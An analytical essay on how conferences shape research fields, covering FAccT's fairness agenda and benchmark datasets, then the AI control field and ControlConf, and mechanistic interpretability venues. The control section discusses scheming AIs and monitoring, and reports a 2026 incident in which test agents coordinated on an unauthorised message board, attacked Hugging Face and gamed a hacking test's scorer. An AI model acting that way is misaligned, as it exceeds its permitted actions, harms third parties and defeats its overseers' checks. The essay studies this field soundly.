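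Two researchers in Tübingen wrote AutoAttack and a group spread over three universities built RobustBench, both with little involvement from conference organisers. NeurIPS published the RobustBench paper in its new datasets and benchmarks track in 2021, about a year after the website opened. Goodfellow's point that defenders had yet to win even the easy game still holds, since the best network on RobustBench misclassifies about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack.

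## Fairness research since 2018: how far the conference changed its own agenda

In 2018 Sebastian Benthall complained that the new fairness conference was turning ethics into mathematics. Over the next few years its organisers redefined the conference's subject, gave law and social science their own tracks, and voted against having two of the largest technology companies as sponsors. The 2026 programme is very different from the first. But people who develop fairness methods, many of whom publish elsewhere, still test them on datasets that predate the conference.

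### A big tent

The conference's bylaws (FAccT, 2023) name the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, as its partner from January 2019. That month, the conference's committees agreed on a strategic plan. The conference wanted to be a "home" for both computer scientists and people from other disciplines, and described its approach to topics as a big tent (FAccT, 2019).

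The plan was broad, but it ruled out work on purely hypothetical problems and work without "deep engagement with the social component" of a problem. Applied strictly, the second rule would exclude a paper that proved a theorem about fairness metrics without discussing courts or lenders. FAccT's 2026 call for papers repeats both rules in nearly the same words.

Law and social science shared a single track in 2018, but each had its own at the 2020 conference in Barcelona. The organisers also added sessions called CRAFT, for Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency. One CRAFT workshop was a fair for zines, or home-made magazines, where groups such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had tables. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) call it the conference's most successful attempt to feature activists, and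 add that it took place outside the conference venue, in a flower shop that Google's AI ethics team had rented. Immediately after the 2020 conference, FAT* changed its name to FAccT, according to its *Sponsors and Supporters* page.

The organisers write the call for papers and choose the tracks, so these reforms are easy to trace to them. It is harder to establish whether the reforms changed what researchers work on.

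### Five traps

The conference had by then published a much more detailed criticism than Benthall's. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues, appeared at the 2019 meeting. They argued that computer scientists usually draw a boundary around a model's inputs and outputs and then define fairness inside it, although people experience the whole system as fair or unfair, including the officials who use the model. They described five mistakes that follow, which they called traps:

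- Framing: researchers leave out parts of the system that affect whether it is fair.
- Portability: they move a tool from one social setting to another where its assumptions fail.
- Formalism: they treat fairness as a formula, although people also judge it by procedure and context, and argue about its meaning.
- Ripple effect: they overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it.
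- Solutionism: they never ask whether the best answer involves technology at all.

Suppose a risk tool wrongly labels 20% of harmless defendants as high risk in each of two groups, so it is fair by that measure. If judges detain 90% of the people with that label in one group and 50% in the other, they wrongly detain 18% of the first group's harmless defendants and 10% of the second's. A researcher who looks only at the tool's labels would miss this difference. She could detect it by adding the judges' decisions to her data, so the framing trap is partly a technical problem. But more data cannot settle what fairness means or whether the court should have bought the tool, so the formalism and solutionism traps are not technical problems.

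This criticism came from people near the top of the field. Two of the paper's writers, boyd and Sorelle Friedler, had helped run the 2018 conference, and Friedler and a third, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had done some of the early technical work on fairness. Reviewers accepted a paper in which insiders told the conference's largest group of authors that much of their work was misconceived.

Laufer and colleagues later found that this was the most cited paper in the conference's cluster of work on social science, ethics and accountability. That shows influence, but researchers can cite the five traps and still fall into all of them, so the papers themselves are better evidence of change.

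### What the conference published

Laufer and colleagues downloaded 224 papers from the first four conferences, 2018 to 2021, including 38 published only as abstracts. They read the papers and labelled them by topic, method and dataset, allowing several labels for each. They also ran software that groups papers by vocabulary, mapped who cited whom, and sent a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers.

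Fairness was a topic in 69% of the papers, while accountability and transparency were each a topic in 26%. Most of the fairness papers looked at differences in outcomes between social groups, and few looked at whether a procedure was fair. Legal, social science and ethics papers became more common over the four years, and accountability grew as a topic every year. But the work on accountability was mostly about how companies could govern themselves through technical audits or industry standards, and little of it addressed regulation.

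The growth figures come from the vocabulary software, and Laufer and colleagues rescaled each topic against its own average, so the results show the direction of change more reliably than its size. The questionnaire is weaker evidence. Only 60 people (6.5%) replied, and the mailing list left out people whose papers the conference had rejected, unless they had also reviewed, organised or published there. None of those who described their politics chose conservative or libertarian. Laufer and colleagues also acknowledge that they started out convinced that the conference needed more diverse topics and politics. One of them, Jon Kleinberg, had helped prove that measures of fairness conflict.

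Even so, some of the replies are useful because they differ from what such a group might be expected to think. Respondents rated the development of algorithms fairly high for intellectual merit but considerably lower as a priority for the future. Several complained of hostility towards engineers, and one asked whether members wanted to do things or to complain about things. By 2021, some computer scientists already felt that the correction had gone too far, while others thought it had barely started.

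The ninth conference took place in Montréal in June 2026. FAccT (2026) received a record 985 full papers, 21% more than the year before, and accepted 325. The accepted papers divided by main subject as follows:

| Main focus area, 2026 | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
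| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

A paper proposing a fairer algorithm would most naturally go under system development, which now makes up a tenth of the programme, compared with almost a quarter for studies of how people experience computer systems. Some of the older statistical work has probably moved into the evaluation category, which also accepts new metrics, so technical research has not shrunk to 10%. Still, algorithmic fairness and bias is now one of 36 suggested topics, along with environmental impact, labour, and "resistance, refusal, and contestation" of computer systems.

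Law's share of the conference's papers does not seem to have grown, despite the reforms. Laufer and colleagues labelled 9.9% of the early papers as law, roughly 22 papers in four years. The 2026 conference alone accepted 30 law papers, or 9% of its total. The two percentages are defined differently, because an early paper could have several labels and a 2026 paper has one main area. If they are roughly comparable, the number of law papers grew about as fast as the conference. Many lawyers may prefer to publish in law reviews, although the abstract-only option lets them do both.

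The organisers may not be responsible for all of this change. FAccT's chairs published the number of accepted papers in each area but not the number submitted, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers came to prefer different work or authors submitted different work. Someone with a new fairness algorithm can submit it to NeurIPS, where it may reach more readers, and language models have made evaluation a popular subject everywhere. But the tracks, the call and the choice of reviewers from all six areas at least made room for the newcomers, and the papers changed in the same direction. On balance, the conference seems to have corrected its own agenda, with help from these outside developments.

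### Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Of the 224 early papers, 75 used an existing dataset. Laufer and colleagues found that 18.7% of those 75 used Adult, 17.3% COMPAS and 10.7% German Credit. All three are free, small and easy to load, but each has serious problems as a test of fairness.

The Adult dataset comes from the 1994 US census data, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. That was a high income at the time. About 24% of the people in the dataset earned more, but only about 11% of the women. A model can therefore be right 76% of the time, and 89% of the time for women, by answering "no" for everybody. *Retiring Adult* (2021), by Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt and two colleagues, showed that moving the threshold changes both how unfair a model appears and how much accuracy it loses when a fairness method is applied. A finding that a fairness method sacrifices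 little accuracy on Adult may hold only at the $50,000 threshold.

They built a replacement from newer census surveys and offered it through a free software package called Folktables. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) describes it as covering every US state over several years, with tasks on employment, health, transport and housing. Researchers can use it to check whether a method that works in one state or year also works in another. One income task keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can stand in for Adult. Hardt had co-founded the first FAT/ML workshop, so this was again an insider trying to correct the field, though he and his colleagues published at NeurIPS.

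The problems with COMPAS are harder to fix. In *It's COMPASlicated*, also from 2021, Michelle Bao and colleagues objected to using criminal risk data as a general-purpose benchmark. The records contain errors, and their measure of reoffending depends on whom the police arrest. More importantly, researchers who treat the data as a table of numbers lose touch with the decisions that courts make, so a better score is weak evidence of justice for defendants. Even with cleaner data, researchers would need to work with people who understand the courts, or stop using the data to compare general methods.

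The German Credit dataset has only 1,000 borrowers. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) notes that the data date from the 1970s and include too many bad loans. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that a column labeled "moral" in the original German is translated as "credit history" in a corrected version.

Researchers also prepare these files differently. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) compares African-American defendants with everyone else in a version of COMPAS with 6,172 people, while *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) compares only Black and white defendants in a version with 5,278. Both choices are defensible, but the results are not strictly comparable. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found that researchers often leave out minority groups and fail to document such choices.

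Nobody seems to have measured the three datasets' share year by year since 2021, but the available counts show little sign of a collapse. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), which covers methods for training one model across many separate data holders, found Adult in 33 of 48 studies and COMPAS in 12. It called Adult overused and pointed to the newer census data. In software engineering, *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that Adult and German Credit were the most common datasets, with German Credit used in 37 studies. Surveys like these include many papers from before the newer census data existed, so their counts would be slow to show a decline.

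Individual papers suggest that researchers add the new data without dropping the old. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* and *The Pokémon Theorem* both use the new census income task alongside Adult and COMPAS. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) describes its five datasets, which also include Adult and COMPAS, as well established and in no need of further cleaning. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson and Fabris (2025) still complain that much of the research relies on a narrow and often arbitrary selection of datasets, and they offer 44 in a common format.

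Adult is the clearest case of lock-in in fairness research. Critics published their objections, a free and larger alternative has existed since 2021, and people who know about the alternative go on reporting results on the original as well. A researcher who dropped Adult would lose the comparison with hundreds of earlier results, and a reviewer might ask for it anyway. (Reporting both is a sensible way out for one paper, but it keeps the old benchmark alive for the next.)

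The conference is hard to blame for researchers' reliance on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, since both were public before it first met. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* loaded its datasets from an IBM fairness toolkit, which influences researchers' choice of data more directly than any call for papers. FAccT's reviewers could reject papers that rely on Adult, but this would barely affect researchers in software engineering or federated learning.

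### Whose data

Repeated use of these datasets also affected whom the conference studied. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 and found 128 that used human data from an identifiable country. Of these, 84% studied only people from Western countries, and 63% studied only people from the United States. Nine papers studied only non-Western people. Adult, COMPAS and German Credit were still the three most common datasets, in that order.

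Septiandri and colleagues' finding that Americans made up 93.6% of all participants should be interpreted with care, because they counted a dataset again each time a paper used it. The 1,000 borrowers in German Credit were therefore counted as 13,000 participants, and large census files dominate the total. The count by paper is more informative. It does not depend only on existing datasets, because they found no statistically significant difference between papers that used such datasets and those based on newly collected data, though the second group looked slightly less Western.

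The comparable figure at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, was 76%. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026) reports that a follow-up study found 37% at ICWSM, a conference on the web and social media. Researchers can collect posts from dozens of countries online, which must account for some of that gap. Still, other computer scientists studied a wider range of people, so the skew at FAccT was not inevitable.

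Some of this reliance on American data is defensible. A paper about American discrimination law needs American data, and Septiandri and colleagues point out that many of these papers concern Native American, Hispanic or Black people, who are not typical of the groups that science has over-studied. It is harder to defend testing a general method only on Americans. Following all of Ding's advice and replacing Adult would improve the benchmark but not widen its geography, because the new data also come from the US census.

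The organisers have tried to make it easier to attend. In 2026 they sent final decisions on 15 April, ten weeks before the conference, partly to give authors time to get visas.

### Company money

Technology companies have funded the conference and employed some of its organisers and authors. They also make many of the systems it studies. Young and colleagues argue that this amounts to corporate capture, in which the companies gain a reputation for ethics and the conference treats political conflicts as technical problems.

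Their main example is a 2021 paper in which Christo Wilson and colleagues audited hiring software from Pymetrics. The company funded the researchers at Northeastern University and agreed the scope of the audit with them. Four of the eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including the chief executive. The auditors checked the software against the 80% rule for selection rates and found that it passed. Wilson was on the conference's executive committee at the time.

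The published paper disclosed these arrangements and stated that the company had not altered the methods or results. Young and colleagues object that the company defined the question, though they do not show that any result was wrong. They think it unlikely that the researchers would have submitted the paper if the software had failed the audit. They also say that Pymetrics used the paper's acceptance in its marketing, but the company page they cite is dated May 2020, the year before the conference published the audit.

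Part of the evidence for the wider argument comes from medicine, where reviews have repeatedly found that company funding is associated with results that favour the company. Nobody has done a similar review for FAccT. One audit and a list of sponsors show that the conditions for bias exist. That is a good reason for disclosure rules, but it does not show how much the agenda has changed.

In March 2021 the conference suspended Google's sponsorship after the company fired two leading researchers on AI ethics. CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* points out that the conference kept DeepMind's sponsorship, although DeepMind has the same parent company as Google. In 2022 the steering committee voted against sponsorship from Google and Meta but again accepted it from DeepMind.

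The conference then commissioned a review from Solon Barocas, the other founder of FAT/ML, and the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) reported that companies gave 71% of the $365,000 in sponsorship for 2022. Eighteen of the 72 steering committee members had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference, including seven with ties to Microsoft. Barocas was one of the seven, and he and Hildebrandt disclosed this conflict of interest in the review.

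The same membership list shows that the founders were a small minority of the committee. Its 72 members included Barocas and at least four other participants in the 2014 workshop, along with Salvatore Ruggieri and Bettina Berendt from the older European research on discrimination. The bylaws limit members to two consecutive two-year terms, so even a founder can serve no more than four years in a row.

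Barocas and Hildebrandt argued for continuing to take company money. They said foundations are not neutral either, since many are funded by industry fortunes and invest in the same companies. A large conference seeking foundation grants might also take money away from campaigning groups. In 2022, registration fees covered less than half the cost of essentials such as the venue and streaming, while the conference spent $190,000 on travel and accessibility grants. With less company money, fewer students and people from poorer countries might therefore be able to attend, which would make the other imbalance worse.

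The review contains 22 recommendations, and the conference has adopted some of them. FAccT now publishes statements of steering committee members' funding. Under its *Sponsorship Policy*, sponsors cannot choose speakers or papers or decide how the conference spends their money, and accepting a sponsor does not imply endorsement. The policy does not limit any one sponsor's share, although the review proposed a 20% limit. The policy also no longer requires a vote on every new sponsor, only on those that draw two objections from the committee. This change follows the review's advice to give organisers more discretion, but it also makes it easier for a new company to become a sponsor.

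One weakness that the Pymetrics case exposed remains. In its author guide for the 2027 conference, FAccT (2026) tells authors to leave statements of competing interests out of the version that reviewers read, because the statements could reveal who wrote the paper. The people who decide to accept a paper may therefore not know about a conflict that readers learn of once it is published.

Members disagree about what to do next. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) describes an online vote that grew out of a CRAFT session at the 2025 conference. Participants wrote short statements about the conference, and 128 people voted on them. The voters were self-selected and amounted to about 6.5% of the members of the conference's main online channel. They recognised the conference's tilt towards the United States and the West, and 71% wanted local meetings for people who could not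 get visas, which nobody opposed. They did not agree on how much corporate money or presence was acceptable. Only 3% supported cutting sponsorship by ending financial support for attendees, and 72% opposed it. Most voters did not feel able to say whether the conference was good at carrying out what members had asked for in earlier years.

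## AI control from 2023 to 2026: a field whose founders also run its conference

AI control, the study of safeguards that should still work if an AI system is trying to undermine them, is about three years old. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, has been at its centre throughout. It wrote the founding paper, advises companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and co-hosts ControlConf, the field's conference. ControlConf has met only twice, and its organisers do not seem to have named a programme committee. FAccT's founders, by contrast, are now a small minority on a committee whose members serve fixed terms.

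### From a paper to a conference

The idea of limiting what an AI can do, as an alternative to shaping its goals, is older than the field. Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI*, a journalist's account of the second ControlConf, traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Redwood's 2023 paper, *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, gave researchers a way to test the idea in experiments, with GPT-4 playing the role of a deceptive AI. ICML later selected the paper for a talk.

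Redwood Research was reviving an idea with a poor reputation. Its paper *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* concedes that people worried about an AI takeover had already considered and rejected similar arguments. Newcomers often proposed control as a reason for optimism without asking whether powerful AIs would evade detection or collude. In April 2024, two Redwood researchers defended their version on the AXRP podcast episode *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, whose topics included the cost of monitoring and whether control is evil. Greenblatt also took part in an early online dialogue, *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, so people were already arguing about the framing before the field held its first meeting.

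Redwood hosted the first ControlConf in London on 27–28 March 2025 with FAR.AI, another AI safety nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. FAR.AI's event page, *London ControlConf 2025* (2025), gives three aims. The first, to discuss strategy, including which research was most pressing, is openly about setting an agenda. The other two are to help newcomers understand the state of the field and to involve experts in policy and information security.

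Redwood's *Announcing ControlConf 2026* (2026) dates the previous ControlConf to February 2025, which would imply an extra meeting. The date is almost certainly a mistake, because Luthien, whose founder attended, calls the March meeting the inaugural conference in *ControlConf London 2025*, and FAR.AI's *ControlConf 2026* (2026) calls the next one the second annual ControlConf.

That second meeting drew 200 people to Berkeley, California, on 18–19 April 2026. AISI was no longer a host, although one of its researchers spoke. The aims were almost word for word the same as the previous year's. On the first evening, attendees could play a game in which each player was both an AI with secret tasks and a monitor who earned points for catching the others. The game meets one of Lampel and Meyer's criteria for a field-configuring event, that it include some ceremony or drama.

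### Getting in

ControlConf seems to have no open submissions, peer review or proceedings. In its announcement, Redwood asks people to apply to attend and lists fifteen topics it expects them to discuss. This list is the closest thing to a call for papers. FAR.AI promises recordings of the talks on its event page, *Berkeley ControlConf 2026* (2026), which has a heading for a programme committee but no names under it. Researchers who want a peer-reviewed publication have to send their work to a conference such as ICML, as Redwood did.

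ControlConf's organisers have less power over careers than FAccT's reviewers do, because nobody needs a ControlConf paper to get a job. But they have more power over who takes part, because they choose both the speakers and the audience. A researcher who disagrees with them cannot get onto the programme by writing a paper that anonymous reviewers like.

People can also enter the field through hackathons. Apart Research, which organises weekend research competitions on AI safety, ran the first with Redwood and AISI straight after the London meeting, according to its *AI Control Hackathon 2025 at LISA* (2025). The second was on 20–22 March 2026, four weeks before the Berkeley meeting. Apart Research (2026) offered the winning project a fully funded trip to ControlConf, along with a $2,000 prize pool and invitations to its fellowship. Entrants needed no background in AI safety.

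AI Safety Tracker, an events listing, counts more than 700 participants, 126 projects and over 30 judges at the hackathon. Even if several projects win prizes, very few of those people will gain admission to a conference of 200 that way, so the hackathon probably matters more for the tools it spreads. According to Apart Research's *AI Control Hackathon* (2026), entrants would build and test safeguards with ready-made environments such as ControlArena and SHADE-Arena. An AISI researcher also introduced ControlArena in a talk. Most weekend projects never become papers, but in the urn model, 126 projects built with similar tools still add many balls for a field this small.

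Redwood's staff are prominent at these events too. Tyler Tracy of Redwood co-organised the 2026 hackathon and gave two of the scheduled talks, and his colleague Aryan Bhatt gave the keynote. NeurIPS bars workshop organisers from speaking at their own workshop, but independent events are not bound by that rule. Redwood's prominence may also have an innocent reason, since few people can explain a new field and most of them work in a handful of places.

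Jai Dhyani, Luthien's founder, for example, went to London to get feedback on his company's approach and meet control researchers. A year later he spoke in the hackathon's series of talks, where Apart Research's *HackTalk* (2026) advertised his software as bringing "Redwood-style AI control" to real deployments.

Funding is harder to trace because the hosts have not published what the conference costs or who pays for it. The prizes are small. By early August 2025 AISI had announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, but Geoffrey Irving's notice, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025), stresses complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification. The fund is therefore weak evidence that money is drawing people to control in particular.

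### Who spoke

FAR.AI lists 19 London sessions, each under one speaker. FAR.AI's write-up, *London ControlConf 2025* (2025), adds a co-presenter and an interviewer, which makes 21 people. No comparable list exists for Berkeley, since the event page shows no sessions, but FAR.AI's report on that meeting names 11 speakers. Their employers were as follows:

| Employer | London 2025 | Berkeley 2026 |
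|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 3 | 2 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI | 4 | 1 |
| Other organisations | 11 | 6 |
| Not stated | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 11 |

Only Bhatt and Alex Mallen appear in both columns, and both work at Redwood. The number of returning speakers may well be higher, because the Berkeley report covers only selected talks and doesn't name all the OpenAI and Anthropic representatives who described their companies' safeguards.

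Going by these figures, Redwood did not fill the programme with its own staff. London's speakers included Steve Kelly, a former FBI agent who talked about how national security agencies deal with disloyal employees, and Sam Watts of Lakera, which sells protection for language models. Most people on the list worked for neither a host nor a leading AI company.

However, speakers' employers are only a rough measure of their independence. Fabien Roger spoke in London as an Anthropic researcher but had previously worked on control at Redwood. Tomek Korbak of AISI spoke about how a developer could argue that its control measures are sufficient, a subject on which Redwood and AISI have published together. At Constellation's *Unsupervised Learning*, a day of research discussions, seven people led the session on control. Two were from Redwood, three from Anthropic (including Roger), and one each from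 Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to the notice for his talk *AI Control in High Stakes Settings*, Bhatt divides his time between research and "high-level strategy for the field of AI Control", a role few researchers in an established field could have.

### The objection that control addresses the wrong failures

The best-known criticism of the field came out in January 2025, two months before the London meeting. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth accepted that control might do what its supporters want, but argued that it would make little difference to whether humanity survives.

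Wentworth divides the future into two stages. AI first becomes roughly as capable as people, and later becomes superintelligent. Control research concentrates on the first stage and on scheming, in which an AI deliberately works against its developers while hiding the fact. He thinks the second stage is far more dangerous. Companies hope to use first-stage AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and in his most typical disaster that AI isn't scheming at all:

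1. A company asks its AI to solve the safety problems of superintelligence.
2. The AI produces what Wentworth calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong.
3. The company's researchers can't tell, because nobody can safely test such a plan by building a superintelligence.
4. They believe the problem is solved, go ahead, and find out too late.

A safeguard against deliberate sabotage would not help here, because there was no sabotage. Wentworth considered a 2% to 20% chance of successful scheming by early AI a reasonable estimate, but he thought most of the danger came from elsewhere.

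Shlegeris called this a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but found it "very unconvincing" as a reason to give control less than about 20% of safety research. Stopping early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research seemed robustly good to him, and he felt that the burden of proof was to some extent on sceptics. He also admitted that he had never justified a numerical estimate of the problem's importance in detail. Another reply disputed the goal, arguing that first-stage AI does not have to solve superintelligence in one go and only has to help produce AIs trustworthy and capable enough to take over safety research from people.

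One commenter put numbers into Wentworth's model. If the first stage carries a 10% risk of disaster and the second a 99% risk, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Spending a billion dollars on control might cut the first risk to 5%, which would raise the chance of surviving both to 0.95%. Spending the same money on alignment might cut the second risk to 98%, which would raise that chance to 1.8%.

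In this example, spending on alignment achieves 18 times as much as spending on control, although the commenter concluded that both were worth funding. Each billion roughly doubles the odds of surviving one stage. If the second stage carried a risk of only 30%, the same doubling would make alignment spending about three times as useful as control spending. The figures are invented, but they show how much the comparison depends on a person's view of superintelligence, which no experiment on control can settle.

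Shlegeris counts getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control, but he said Redwood had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes "because it's simpler for various technical reasons". The hosts recommend the control framing on similar grounds. In its report on Berkeley, FAR.AI writes that the framing turns safety into a question about what a model can do, which is easier to answer empirically than a question about what it wants. Goodfellow similarly defended the norm-bounded game as a tractable problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. Control assumes a more realistic adversary than that game did, but a good result against scheming is equally weak evidence about other problems, such as slop.

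About eight months later, Wentworth returned to the discussion and said that neither he nor Shlegeris had argued their real disagreement at length. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

### Critics at the meetings

A conference whose first aim is to discuss strategy would be a natural place for that debate. Wentworth is not among the named speakers at either meeting, and no session title or summary mentions his essay. The hosts have not published a list of attendees, so he or people who agree with him may have been in the audience.

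Kathleen Finlinson of Eleos Research, which works on the welfare of AI systems, came closest to being an outside critic. In London she argued for balancing control with cooperation, because advanced AIs may eventually deserve moral consideration. Her objection to relying on control alone differs from Wentworth's. People who doubt that anyone can keep enough control over AI organized a separate *Limits to Control Workshop*.

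The Berkeley conference included more criticism from inside the field. Bhatt warned that many current techniques would become obsolete or need substantial changes if AI companies could no longer read their models' reasoning. Tanya Verma, co-founder of the company Tinfoil, argued that companies' internal safeguards are not enough without outside checks. According to FAR.AI, the opening talk suggested that the field may need companies willing to give up some capability for safety more than it needs new techniques.

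Mallen, an employee of the host, gave the talk that came closest to Wentworth's point, though it covered only part of his objection. He discussed AIs that mostly care about scoring well on the current task, and one of the dangers FAR.AI lists for such AIs is "sloppy work on hard-to-check tasks". In its announcement, Redwood had also asked how far control should extend to motives other than scheming. Wentworth may not deserve the credit for this part of the programme, because one of the first replies to his essay cited an existing proposal by Josh Clymer to extend control evaluations beyond scheming. Clymer was working at Redwood by the time of the London meeting.

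This is some evidence that a venue run by founders can correct itself, but the correction is limited. Mallen's talk would widen the field to cover more kinds of AI, while Wentworth wanted people to work on something other than control. An organisation built around control is unlikely to invite many speakers who say that.

### The Hugging Face attack

The field's planning already depended on outsiders before the summer of 2026. Several talks at Berkeley used an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of a one-in-four chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2028. Nearly all the keynote speakers agreed that most of the risk still lay in the future.

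Three months later, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They were trying to get past a common test of hacking ability.

OpenAI asked Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an outside investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, now Redwood's chief scientist, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They published their findings on 26 August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Cotra had spoken at Berkeley in April about how third parties could evaluate control measures.

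OpenAI would probably have chosen her and Greenblatt even if ControlConf had never been held, because METR was already known for evaluating AI systems and Greenblatt had helped found the field. Their standing predated the conference, and the investigation then raised Redwood's further by putting its name in newspapers.

The company also had considerable control over the work. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited the analysis to events between 7 and 13 July. Redwood's copy of the report, by Wijk and colleagues, gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says OpenAI defined the incident as the period 7–13 July. The investigators wrote that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Critics of FAccT's Pymetrics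 audit objected that Pymetrics had defined the question. The same concern applies here, although nobody could have studied these agents without OpenAI's records.

Whether the incident changed what control researchers work on is a separate question. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If an experienced researcher was surprised, others in the field probably were too. According to Greenblatt, the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it. That looks more like the score-seeking AIs Mallen describes than a long-term plot to seize power, so it supports the wider framing some speakers proposed in April.

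Redwood's recent writing fits this. Four of the six latest posts on its front page are about a particular company's models, training or monitoring. One describes how a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. But METR's David Rein had done similar work at Anthropic before the Berkeley meeting, and FAR.AI was already reporting in May that leading companies were using control-like systems. The attack seems to have sped up an existing shift towards real deployments. The companies decide who sees those deployments, so they may now have more influence over the field's agenda than the people who choose ControlConf's speakers.

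### Applying the four tests

Judging by the order of events, ControlConf did not originate the field's problem or the ControlArena test environment. Redwood published the framing in 2023, more than a year before the London meeting, and based it on a distinction that dates from at least 2014. Hackathon entrants were using ControlArena as soon as that meeting ended, too early for it to have grown out of the conference. Redwood and AISI did, however, help to create the conference as well as the framing and the test environment.

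The hosts choose speakers and attendees, publish a list of topics, and support a competition that supplies the tools, all of which could influence the field. There is little evidence that any of this changed anyone's research. The best example is Luthien's statement that conversations in London "directly informed" a framework it published two weeks later. Because the conference has no submissions, researchers cannot compare what people wanted to present with what the organisers accepted, as they could in principle at FAccT.

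It is too early to test for lock-in, because Wentworth's essay is less than two years old and ControlConf has met only once since the London conference. The reasons for studying control have also grown stronger as companies give agents more to do, so the field's continued popularity would not be evidence of lock-in even if it were older. Wentworth also offers no replacement that control researchers could adopt soon, because nobody can reliably measure slop in work that people can't check.

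Comparison is also difficult because hardly anyone with access to the most capable models has developed safeguards without some contact with Redwood. It advises two of the leading AI companies, has investigated a third, and has worked with the British government. Computer security offers a partial comparison. As Kelly told the London audience, security agencies vet their staff, keep monitoring them and plan for incidents, because any employee might turn out to be disloyal. They had worked on that assumption for decades before Redwood applied it to AI, which suggests that people facing this problem arrive at this framing with or without a conference.

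## Young venues in other parts of alignment research

ControlConf's organisers choose both its speakers and its audience. Researchers in other parts of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, have organised their first meetings differently. Those in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal workings, hold open workshops at the big machine learning conferences. Those who study mathematical alignment theory and AI welfare hold smaller meetings of their own. All of these venues are too young for the lock-in test, but their organisers' choices are already visible.

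### Two communities studying the same models

According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, language researchers were examining the insides of neural networks by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the ACL family of conferences. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began using the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for their research on image recognition. Olah wanted to distinguish this research from the dominant method of the time, which highlighted the pixels that had most influenced a model's answer.

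His community moved to language models from 2021 without engaging with the people already studying them. Until mid-2023 it mostly shared results on blogs and forums or at invitation-only workshops. Language researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old methods. Deep learning researchers had similarly overlooked nine years of security research on spam and malware. In both cases the older group had a popular workshop, but it had no effect on the newcomers because they did not attend.

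The newer community held its first academic workshop at ICML in July 2024. The organisers' announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, calls the event a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy, so the organisers did not think they were creating a field. They invited Olah to speak, offered $1,750 in prizes and welcomed negative results and software as well as papers. BlackboxNLP had tried to unite the two groups with a panel in 2023, but Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the newer group preferred its own workshops and general machine learning conferences.

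By then many language researchers had begun to call their work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this largely to the newer community's energy and resources. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, had granted millions of dollars for such research, and students were keen to work on it. The name was already four years old when the first workshop met.

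Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a third workshop, that the second, at NeurIPS in December 2025, attracted over 600 people. The older group still holds its own meeting, and BlackboxNLP (2025) accepted 28 full papers and 26 abstracts in November 2025.

The newer workshop's selection rules are broad. In its July call for papers, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked only for a convincing argument that a paper helps people use a network's internal states to understand it. The workshop's *Reminder* (2025) invited replications and critiques, and warned that the organisers would reject papers that played down or omitted significant limitations. However, the workshop does not publish proceedings, so a critique accepted there does little for its author's career.

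### A benchmark for explanations

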